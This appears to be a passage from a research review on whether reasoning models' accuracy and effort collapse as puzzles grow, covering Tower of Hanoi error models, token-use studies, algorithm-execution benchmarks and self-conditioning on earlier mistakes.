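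The baseline fits some of the numbers well. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, which corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.3%. At that accuracy, the formula predicts a 3% success rate with nine disks, or about one success in 25 attempts, and R1 succeeded in almost none.

A constant error rate explains Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results less well, because it would produce a more gradual collapse. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 24 correct attempts out of 25, the formula predicts a success rate of about 71% with eight disks, but the actual rate was close to zero. Sinha and colleagues also treat the constant rate as a simplification, and in their own experiments step accuracy declined as the task went on.

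Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula for long, repetitive tasks, which they present as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. They too find that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. In their account, a model has to pick out the few relevant tokens from a long context at every step, and it does this slightly imprecisely. The imprecision builds up with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable parameters: a noise rate r and a number q that roughly counts the plausible wrong tokens. With q = 2, it reduces to

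accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task.

This curve stays flat for longer before it drops. If we measure length in moves and choose r so that accuracy is 18% at 255 moves, the formula gives almost 100% at 31 moves and 5% at 511. A constant error rate fitted to the same 18% gives only 81% at 31 moves. A model can therefore solve the puzzle almost every time with five disks (31 moves) and rarely with nine (511 moves), even though its errors grow smoothly.

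Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most results closely, though it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. This makes a sharp drop in accuracy weaker evidence of a fundamental barrier, but it doesn't prove that the errors arise in the way they describe, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

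### Taking the randomness out

In their reply on long solutions, Shojaee and colleagues address a narrower idea, that the models fail because of random sampling. Over thousands of random draws, a model will occasionally pick an unlikely token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token.

The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it did no better than with sampling. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine in the Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World. With sampling, it had solved 44.1% of its attempts at four blocks.

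The test rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause of R1's failures, but not compounding errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong. If that happens at one move in a hundred, the errors add up just as they do with sampling. The test is also small. At temperature zero, a model gives practically the same response every time, so each puzzle size effectively gets a single attempt.

The short puzzles give Shojaee and colleagues a better argument. Models collapsed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. If they got each move right 99% of the time, they would solve the first puzzle 90% of the time and the second 79%. For success to drop to 5%, accuracy per move would have to fall to about 76% in River Crossing and 88% in Checker Jumping. The formula still describes what happens at such rates,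 but it doesn't explain why the models get so many individual moves wrong.

The notation may partly explain the collapse in Checker Jumping. *LEAD* (2026) sorted o4-mini's errors by type and found that the model mostly chose the wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi, while in Checker Jumping it mostly chose an acceptable move and then carried it out incorrectly. The paper attributes this to language models' trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. A Checker Jumping board is written as a row of identical Rs and Bs, whereas each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number. This explanation is more plausible for large boards than for one with four checkers of each colour, which has only nine squares. Still, it suggests that a puzzle's difficulty could depend on how the experimenter writes it down.

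### Asking for a program

If the models know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and fail only at writing out every move, they should do well when asked for the method. Lawsen asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The full list would have 32,767 moves and take more than 300,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 answered in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen calls "very high accuracy". Lawsen gives no success rates and admits there were too few trials for a proper statistical test.

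The result is believable, but a model could reproduce such a well-known program from memory. It shows that the models know the algorithm, which hardly anyone disputed, but not whether they can follow it for 255 moves.

In a more informative test, Khan and colleagues let o4-mini write and run Python code for River Crossing. The model had failed on five pairs without tools, but it now solved every puzzle they tried with two to five pairs, usually by writing a program that systematically searches all possible positions. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did too.

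With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there are too many positions for such a search, and both models began with a faulty shortcut. GPT-4o ran its program and presented an invalid solution. But o4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed, switched to a method that moves people in pairs, and checked the new solution before giving it. Khan and colleagues conclude that the models in the Apple study failed because of a restrictive interface, not poor reasoning. They base this on a handful of conversations, so it isn't clear how often o4-mini would catch its own mistake.

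Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would have hidden what they wanted to test, just as software would in an exam where students have to integrate by hand. This is fair, but they also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex code. This second argument is weak because a search program takes a few dozen lines to write, and the computer then carries out thousands of steps without error. People also write programs for calculations they could never do accurately in their heads, and o4-mini's results on five pairs are a similar example.

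### One move at a time

Two groups tried to make the Tower of Hanoi easier without handing the work to a program. Both removed the need to write a long answer and to remember where the disks are.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time on puzzles with 3 to 10 disks. Its success rate fell as the number of disks rose, and it failed consistently from about eight disks, roughly where the models Apple tested had failed when giving the whole solution at once. The researchers conclude that output limits can't fully explain the failures, and that the models have real difficulty with the puzzle.

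The first half of the conclusion is sound, since each answer was short, but the second half doesn't follow as easily. An attempt still ended at the first mistake, so the model had to make 255 correct moves in a row to solve the eight-disk puzzle. If it got each move right 99% of the time, it would solve the puzzle in about 8% of attempts, however the experimenter divided up the requests. Ten attempts would often produce no successes.

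Su and colleagues changed this part of the test as well. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated puzzle, in which the model made one move at a time and saw the new position after each. The simulator blocked illegal moves and let the model continue. The model could also recover from a legal but unhelpful move, because the goal can be reached from every legal position in the Tower of Hanoi. Single errors delayed the model but didn't end the attempt, so the formula p^t no longer applies.

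Both models did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they collapsed with fewer disks. They tended to return to positions they had already visited and often repeated the same moves from there, even though they had the full history. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and of a player who moves at random. As the number of disks grew, the choices became less like those of either player, so the models were sticking to a pattern that didn't work rather than moving at random.

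This is the best evidence that the collapse has a cause other than accumulated slips, but there are two large reservations. The researchers ran the interactive test on both models without their reasoning modes, so it provides little direct evidence about reasoning models. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance could have affected the results considerably. One plausible reason for the poor results is that playing move by move prevents a model from relying on a familiar sequence from its training data, as it can when writing out the whole solution.

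### What survives for accuracy and for effort

The accuracy collapse in the Tower of Hanoi is a solid finding about 2025 models working without tools. It occurs at sizes where the answer fits easily within the token budget, and Su and colleagues reproduced it. The failures on River Crossing with three to five pairs are also valid for the models Apple tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with three pairs, so they don't apply to all reasoning models. The results for six or more pairs can't be used as evidence about the models.

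Shojaee and colleagues' interpretation is less well supported. They describe the collapse as a fundamental barrier, but a model with no such barrier and a small, constant error rate per move would produce much the same curve in the Tower of Hanoi. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure whether the accuracy of single moves drops on larger puzzles.

The objections do much less to explain why effort collapsed. Compounding errors don't shorten a model's working, because a model that gets move 60 wrong can still write out the remaining 963 moves of a ten-disk solution. The token limit can't explain why models stop far short of it. Only River Crossing included unsolvable puzzles, but effort also fell on other puzzles.

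Of the objections, only Lawsen's suggestion that models cut long answers short would predict fewer tokens on larger puzzles. It is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk doubles the length of the list of moves. It is less plausible for the path-finding puzzles of Rameshkumar and colleagues, where token counts fell even though the answer grows only in proportion to the size of the puzzle. Khan and colleagues accept that effort falls but consider it sensible, because a person asked to plan thousands of moves in their head would also give up early. Even if they are right, the models stop too soon on some puzzles, since an eight-disk solution needs only a small part of the token budget.

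## Does effort also fall on other tasks and in newer models, and why?

On most other tasks, reasoning models write more as problems get harder, and they often write at great length on problems they get wrong. The main exception among 2026 models is on unsolved mathematics problems, where three models used fewer tokens on failed attempts as the difficulty rating rose. A limited literature search found no repeat of the Apple experiment on a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether current models still write more and then less as a single puzzle grows.

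### Harder problems and failed attempts

Claims about effort rest on two different comparisons. One is between how much a model writes on hard problems and on easy ones, as in the Apple effort curve. The other is between how much it writes in failed and successful attempts at the same problem.

Models fail mostly on hard problems, so comparing the average length of failed and successful attempts can confuse the effect of difficulty with that of failure. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on every easy problem and 20,000 on every hard one, whether or not it gets the answer right. It solves nine of ten easy problems and one of ten hard ones. Its successful attempts average 3,800 tokens and its failed attempts 18,200. The failed attempts are almost five times as long on average, even though failed and successful attempts at problems of the same difficulty are equally long.

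Long failed attempts are also consistent with a collapse in effort, because a model can write a great deal on the medium-sized puzzles it fails and very little on the largest ones.

### Do models write more on harder problems?

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, measured accuracy and token use on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. The current version covers 37 combinations of model and effort setting, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They rated a question as more difficult the smaller its share of correct answers. Across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose with difficulty. On questions that the models rarely solved, it varied widely and was often high.

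Google's models, by contrast, wrote more on the hardest questions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 20,000 tokens on almost every question, then jumped towards its token limit on the hardest few. Gemini 3 Flash made the same jump much earlier, around the 150th question in order of difficulty.

These results are weaker evidence against an effort collapse than they appear. Du and colleagues kept only questions that their reference models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time, which removes most of the problems where a collapse would occur. They then picked the questions with the largest differences in token use between models, so some of the variation comes from the selection.

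In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 series of questions that grow one step at a time, much like the puzzles. One series asks for the result of applying a rule to a matrix N times, with N from 1 to 30. They gave each question to ten open-weight models, eight times per model. They then computed a rank correlation between the number of steps and the number of thinking tokens, which is 1 if tokens always rise with steps and −1 if they always fall.

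Averaged over all the series, the correlation was between 0.967 and 0.995 for nine of the models, which makes a large drop in effort on the hardest questions unlikely. The tenth, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had a correlation of 0.875. On the language questions its correlation was −0.346, so it tended to write less as those questions got harder.

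Some of the other evidence comes from problems that the models can easily solve:

- Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. They compared easier and harder kinds of arithmetic, such as sums without and with a carry. The harder kind took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. These are really 16 comparisons repeated at three settings, and the setting barely changed the token counts on arithmetic.
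- *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's thinking tokens grew linearly with problem size on tasks such as finding the majority value in a list. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect at every size, so the test never reached the range where effort might fall.

Effort also rose in a test that does reach this range. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), four models from 2025 attempted puzzles at several difficulty levels, from "trivial" to "human hard". From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, Kimi K2's from 77.1% to 0.95%, DeepSeek V3.2's from 76.2% to zero and Qwen3 235B's from 69.5% to zero. The models' average outputs rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to about 20,000–61,000.

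This is the most direct counterexample to a general collapse in effort. But in the Apple study, effort began to fall only near the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed, and for most of the models here, only the hardest level is near that point. Token use might still fall on even harder puzzles.

The way a puzzle is presented can also change how effort varies with difficulty. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) cites earlier work in which people spent up to 13 times longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while models barely increased their effort. When the models had to draw a path one step at a time instead, they wrote several times as many tokens, and the number rose with difficulty. However, their paths didn't obey more of the puzzle's rules.

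*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports the exception mentioned at the start. Its benchmark, HorizonMath, contains 113 problems, only ten of which have known solutions. A program can check any proposed answer, for example by comparing a formula with a value computed to many decimal places. The researchers rated the unsolved problems from 1 (probably within reach of known techniques) to 3 (a major breakthrough). On failed runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used fewer tokens as difficulty rose.

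This comparison is cleaner than Apple's in one respect, because it leaves out the successful attempts that dominate the easy end of Apple's curve. It is less clean in other respects, because the ratings are the researchers' own judgment, each model had one attempt at nearly every problem, and the problems differ in much more than size. There may be fewer calculations to try on a problem that needs a major breakthrough than on one that known techniques can solve.

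An effort curve can also go out of date quickly. Du and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,600 tokens per question with 84.5% accuracy, while its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged only 7,500 tokens with 83.0% accuracy.

### Do models write more when they fail?

In HorizonMath, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones for all seven models whose averages Wang and colleagues give:

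| Model | Problems solved, of 113 | Average tokens when right | Average tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 18,400 | 39,900 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 30,100 | 40,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 43,800 | 82,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 16,300 | 23,100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 24,700 | 63,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 18,200 | 62,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 43,500 | 59,200 |

The averages for successful runs are based on very few problems, only one for Kimi K2.6. They also come mostly from the easier problems, so the table compares easy problems with hard ones as much as successful runs with failed ones.

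*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) has more data on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to translate material from a logic textbook into a formal language. Over 694 attempts, the median failure used four to six times as many thinking tokens as the median success. The token counts are estimated from character counts, which hardly matters for a difference this large. Harder items probably account for part of the gap here too.

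*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separates the two comparisons. It reanalyses published data from people and six open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Its main test is H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid.

Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. The models' failed traces were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones overall, but only about 26% longer after controlling for the puzzle, so puzzle difficulty explains most of the raw difference. In contrast, people took about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle.

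Some of the people who failed had evidently stopped early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

The data include only one scored attempt per model on each puzzle. Comparisons on "the same puzzle" are therefore between a model that failed and another that succeeded, and they can't show whether a given model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves it. The pattern held on a test of everyday physical and social intuition, but on a test of relational reasoning, successful traces were longer when Wang analysed the models separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, too few to support much of a conclusion.

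### Effort that doesn't fit the problem

Even if effort usually rises with difficulty, a model can still put too little effort into one problem and too much into another. Zhang and colleagues propose that an efficient model's effort should be proportional to a problem's complexity, which they define as the smallest number of elementary steps that solves it. Nobody can work out that number for most ordinary questions, so they test an implication of the proposal, which is that answering two unrelated questions in one response should take about as many tokens as answering them separately.

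They joined 250 pairs of questions from different areas of mathematics and calculated, with C for the average number of thinking tokens,

deviation = Σ |C(A and B) − (C(A) + C(B))| / Σ (C(A) + C(B)).

If question A takes 2,000 tokens, question B takes 3,000 and the two together take 3,500, the deviation is 1,500 / 5,000 = 0.3. The ten models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, a substantial mismatch, though it is partly due to random variation between attempts. The measure also doesn't show whether the combined question took too many tokens or too few.

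In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens on a squaring question than on a longer question that asked it to work out a sum and then square it. It was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate on the shorter question. With eight attempts per question, as in the main tests, that gap would be a single answer, so the example illustrates the mismatch but is little evidence of how common it is.

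*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports too much reasoning, rather than too little, on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The hardest questions in one benchmark, HiToM, nest several beliefs, along the lines of "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carla will look for the keys?" Raising the effort setting of OpenAI's o3 from lowest to highest reduced its HiToM score from 0.838 to 0.693. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

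The limit on output length may explain some of this. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. Many of the long, wrong responses may therefore have been cut off before they reached an answer, and a higher effort setting would make that more likely. The same problem affects the remedy they tested. When they stopped the small model Qwen3-8B after 1,500 thinking tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706. Shorter thinking may have helped, but so may the guarantee of an answer. On a second benchmark with less deeply nested beliefs, the effort setting made almost no difference.

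Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. For each response they record whether it finished within the limit, whether it was correct and how many tokens it used. The number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens is then

1,000 × (share of responses that finish) × (share of finished responses that are correct) / (average tokens per response).

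They applied this to 25 models on puzzles in which a series of statements changes facts about several people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but they often ran out of space before finishing. Many other models finished but gave a wrong answer. An accuracy score alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

Kaiser and colleagues also divide the number of tokens by how much work a problem requires. That ratio can fall even when effort doesn't collapse. If a 10-step problem takes 1,000 tokens and a 100-step problem takes 5,000, the tokens per step have halved, but the model has written five times as much.

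### What could make effort fall?

There are four main explanations for effort collapse, and more than one may be right. Experimenters have tested two of them by changing the length of the required answer and the way a model is trained. The evidence for the other two is only observational.

The model may cut its response short because the full answer would be very long, as Lawsen suggested for the Tower of Hanoi. But this can't fully explain the drop in effort, because effort also fell on the path-finding puzzles, on HorizonMath, where most answers are a single formula, and when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time.

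Training may discourage long reasoning on problems that a model can't solve. DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero doesn't reward persistence on these problems, because the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. A length penalty would actively discourage it. Suppose each attempt loses 0.1 points per 10,000 tokens. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, one of 5,000 tokens scores −0.05 and one of 30,000 scores −0.30. Training would then favour the shorter failures, and the model would learn to stop early on these problems. None of the experiments described here tests that prediction.

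Du and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with a length penalty that takes problem difficulty into account. Its average output on mathematics questions fell from 41,415 to 23,671 tokens, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.5%. This shows that a penalty can shorten a model's working overall, but not that it makes output fall on the hardest problems.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears more directly on how effort relates to difficulty. They had a stronger model answer pairs of questions, separately and combined, eight times each. From the correct attempts, they chose the traces where the length for the combined question was closest to the sum of the lengths for the separate questions, and trained four smaller models on them. As a control, they trained the same models on correct traces chosen at random.

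Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 points for the control group. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation between effort and difficulty on programming questions rose from 0.151 to 0.914. Training can therefore improve the match between effort and difficulty, at least in small models. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because the benchmarks cut responses off at 10,240 tokens. If the retrained models wrote less, more of their answers would have fitted within the limit.

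Hu and Wang also think effort results from training, because the effort setting made so little difference to the GPT-OSS models. The setting may matter more for other models or harder questions. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 used about 2.8 times as many tokens at "xhigh" as at "medium".

Another possible explanation is that the model settles on an answer too early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces on large puzzles fit this explanation, but the HorizonMath traces suggest the opposite. In those traces, open-weight models switched strategies more often on harder problems, and exploration made up a larger share of the working in their wrong responses than in their correct ones. An experimenter could test the explanation by making a model continue after its first complete answer and checking whether it finds a better one.

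Finally, a model may detect that a problem is hard without adjusting its effort usefully. Wang's reanalysis gives this some support, because the length of the models' traces partly followed how hard the problems were for humans, but the extra length often went into failed attempts. Wang suggests that the decision to continue weighs the improvement expected from another step against the resources it would use. A model would then write too much if it overestimates the value of further work and too little if it underestimates it. This account can fit almost any effort curve unless someone measures the actual value of further work.

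Wang proposes an experiment that would do this by assigning token budgets at random to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem and recording how accuracy changes with the budget. Gong and colleagues came closest with their limits on thinking, but these could only shorten a model's working. Testing an effort collapse requires lengthening it, for example by making a model that would stop after 9,000 tokens go on to 30,000. If its accuracy improved, it had been stopping too soon. If accuracy stayed at zero, stopping early had not lowered it, and Khan and colleagues would be right that doing so is sensible.

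## Can reasoning models carry out an algorithm they are given?

Reasoning models can carry out a given algorithm, but only for a limited number of steps, and the limit varies widely between models and tasks. In 2025, GPT-5 could correctly add more than 2,000 numbers in a single response about four times out of five. Reasoning models from earlier that year mostly failed to list the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, even with the algorithm in the prompt.

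A model may fail a long puzzle because it lacks a method for solving it or because it makes mistakes in carrying the method out. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the model the algorithm. If the prompt specifies every step, any remaining mistakes are errors of execution.

### The algorithm in the prompt

Shojaee and colleagues ran this test on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They added pseudocode, an outline of a program written partly in ordinary words, to the usual puzzle prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, the pseudocode gave the standard recursive method, with a note to keep track of the top disk on each peg. The prompt offered the algorithm as a "scratchpad" but did not require the model to follow it.

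The reasoning models did no better on either puzzle, and their accuracy collapsed at roughly the same sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues had expected improvement because following a method should take much less work than finding one. They conclude that the models have trouble both finding solutions and carrying out steps.

Critics objected that the models had probably memorised the famous Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so including it in the prompt gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues point to Checker Jumping, which the models fail at sooner even though it needs fewer moves, and whose solution seems less familiar to them. If familiarity had hidden the benefit of supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, supplying one for Checker Jumping should have helped, but it didn't.

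This reply is weaker than it looks, because the pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search rather than a solution. The search goes through the board from left to right, tries each legal move, and backs up when stuck. With two checkers of each colour, the solution has 8 moves, but a model that followed the search exactly would make 14 and take back 6 of them at dead ends. The pseudocode also leaves its central routine, TryMove, undefined. Unsurprisingly, the pseudocode didn't help, since following it would be more work than writing down the answer.

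In a much shorter recipe, the colours take turns. With N checkers of each colour, the turns last 1 move, then 2, and so on up to N, then N twice more, then back down to 1. With two of each colour, red makes 1 move, blue 2, red 2, blue 2 and red 1. Once the colour is fixed, there is never more than one legal move, so no search is needed. A prompt with this recipe would have properly tested execution.

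Sinha and colleagues argue that if the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, as critics object, then they were trying to execute it even when it wasn't given to them, so the ordinary results also measure execution. They point out that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong.

Even so, to work out each move with the recursive method, the model has to remember which of several nested copies of the procedure it is in and what remains to be done in each. A method that alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it would have avoided this.

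The collapse point is also a coarse measure. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a prompt that halved a model's error rate per move would shift the collapse by only one disk. A prompt could therefore help moderately even if the collapse still came at "roughly the same point".

### Arithmetic with every step written out

A cleaner test is to write out every step in advance. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models two numbers, x and y, and a list of sums to do with them. Each step combines two earlier values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The example in their prompt has x = 5 and y = 8:

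| Step | Instruction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S1 = x, S2 = y | 5 and 8 |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 13 |
| 2 | S4 = S2 × S3 | 104 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 / S2 | 13 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 − S2 | 5 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 × S6 | 40 |

The model has to return the last value, 40. There is nothing to plan and, at this length, no difficult arithmetic.

The benchmark has 55,000 such examples, each with 5 to 95 steps. Panda and colleagues ran it on 15 models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Most were reasoning models, and none were closed commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The main score is first-answer accuracy, the share of examples in which the model's first answer in the required format is correct. Averaged over all models, it fell from 63% on examples with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95.

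A small constant error rate per step would not produce these two numbers. If 20% of attempts survive 95 steps, each step succeeds about 98.3% of the time, and 92% of attempts should survive 5 steps. The actual figure was 63%, so many of the failures on short procedures must have another cause. Some models could hardly do the task. Olmo 3, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 2.0% over all lengths. In one published output, it answered 42, the number the prompt uses to illustrate the answer format, when the correct result was 8.

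The three largest models did better:

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy over all lengths | Drop in responses with a usable answer, from 5 to 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 60.0% | 13.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 56.6% | 12.5 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.1 trillion | 56.3% | 12.1 points |

Accuracy fell steeply as the procedures got longer, which these averages don't show. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 each lost more than 55 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, so neither can have answered more than 45% of the longest procedures correctly. Larger size alone didn't ensure higher accuracy, since the smallest of the three models was the most accurate.

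Average accuracy was also 23.85 points lower when steps could use results from up to seven steps back than in the simplest version, where each step uses the result just before it. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble retrieving earlier results. That is plausible, but the change also affects the arithmetic. In the example above, one of the two numbers in every step is y. With a longer look-back, a step can multiply two earlier results, so the numbers can grow much faster.

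### Missing and early answers

In many failures, the response contained no answer in the required format. The share of responses with such an answer fell by an average of 24.6 points as the number of steps rose from 5 to 95. Missing answers could account for more than half of the 43-point fall in accuracy, though some of those attempts would have failed anyway. The largest models lost only 12 to 13 points to missing answers, so most of their decline came from wrong ones.

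The models almost never corrected themselves. Counting an attempt as correct if any of its answers was right, rather than only if the first was, raised average accuracy by just 0.03 points.

Panda and colleagues also report that models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contains, and that some answered before showing any steps. This evidence is harder to interpret, because a program counted the steps by looking for labels such as "Step 4" and would miss any step carried out without a label. The prompt also gives contradictory instructions, first to show every intermediate step and then to output only the answer. A model that answers early may simply be following the second instruction. GPT-OSS-120B often answered almost immediately, without visible steps, and it had the highest accuracy of all 15 models.

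### Could rounding and large numbers explain the fall?

The size of the numbers could explain some of the errors. The benchmark is meant to keep each operation simple, but repeated multiplication soon produces enormous numbers. In the procedures that only multiply, half of the correct answers are above 6 × 10^31, and the largest is about 10^190. The scoring program rounds to three decimal places, which doesn't shorten numbers that large, so a model has to reproduce every digit, or at least as many as the program stores. Accuracy was 34.7 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

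But only 5 of the benchmark's 55 sets of examples use multiplication-only procedures. Even if every model solved all of them at 5 steps and none at 95, average accuracy would fall by only about 9 points.

Rounding could matter more, because 35 of the 55 sets mix all four operations. A model that writes 2/3 as 0.667 and later multiplies by 1,000 gets 667 instead of 666.667. The scoring program counts this as wrong, even though the model followed every step. Such differences have more chances to grow in longer procedures. Using whole numbers as inputs changed accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, but this doesn't rule out rounding, because division can turn whole numbers into fractions.

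The program that computes the correct answers also has a flaw. When a step divides by zero, the published code skips that step and every later step that depends on it, without a warning. It can then return an earlier value as the correct answer, and a model that notices the division by zero would be marked wrong. Longer procedures contain more divisions, so this flaw would also tend to lower measured accuracy as length increases, though it's unclear how often it occurs.

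Panda and colleagues checked whether models fail mainly on examples with large answers and found no consistent pattern across models. This result and the small share of pure multiplication make it unlikely that large numbers cause most of the decline. A curve for whole-number addition and subtraction alone would test execution better, because those procedures involve no rounding and their answers stay below 10,000.

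### A running sum

The experiments by Sinha and colleagues avoid these problems by using only small whole numbers and addition. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. The experimenter then names some words, and the model adds their values to a running total. For example, if the first words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total drops to −39. The model only has to execute the task, because it is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words).

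In the first experiment, the experimenter named one word per turn, and the models had to answer without thinking tokens. All but the smallest models got nearly every first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no more knowledge than a small model has.

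In further tests, the models almost never had trouble looking up a value or adding two numbers. When they were given the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy still fell slowly, and it fell faster when they also had to look up the values. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the current state while doing something else.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

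In the running-sum experiment, the models' step accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right amount to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not caused by an early mistake making every later total wrong. For example, a model that reports −38 instead of −39, and then adds 10 to get −28, has made only one mistake.

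The researchers considered two explanations. One is that the conversation gets longer, and models tend to do worse with long texts. The other is that the models may be affected by their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in a likely way, and a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

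To separate the effect of earlier wrong answers from that of conversation length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They kept the conversation length fixed and varied only the share of wrong answers.

Both explanations were partly right. With an entirely correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length does reduce accuracy somewhat. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell steadily in the large models too. Because the experimenters inserted the wrong answers, this is good evidence that the errors themselves reduce accuracy.

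The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue an existing pattern. They also found that the models' traces did not refer back to earlier answers, which would explain the result more simply.

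This result covers one family of reasoning models and one kind of mistake. The software deleted the working from previous turns, so the model's input included only its earlier answers. In a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, a model writes everything in a single response, so its mistakes remain in its context until it finishes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model is unaffected by errors in its current working. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tends to settle on an early wrong solution to a hard puzzle, which suggests that such errors may affect it.

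Other remedies had mixed results. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking, because they also made mistakes while doing it. Deleting old turns worked better. This is safe for a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but not for a task that depends on information from much earlier turns.

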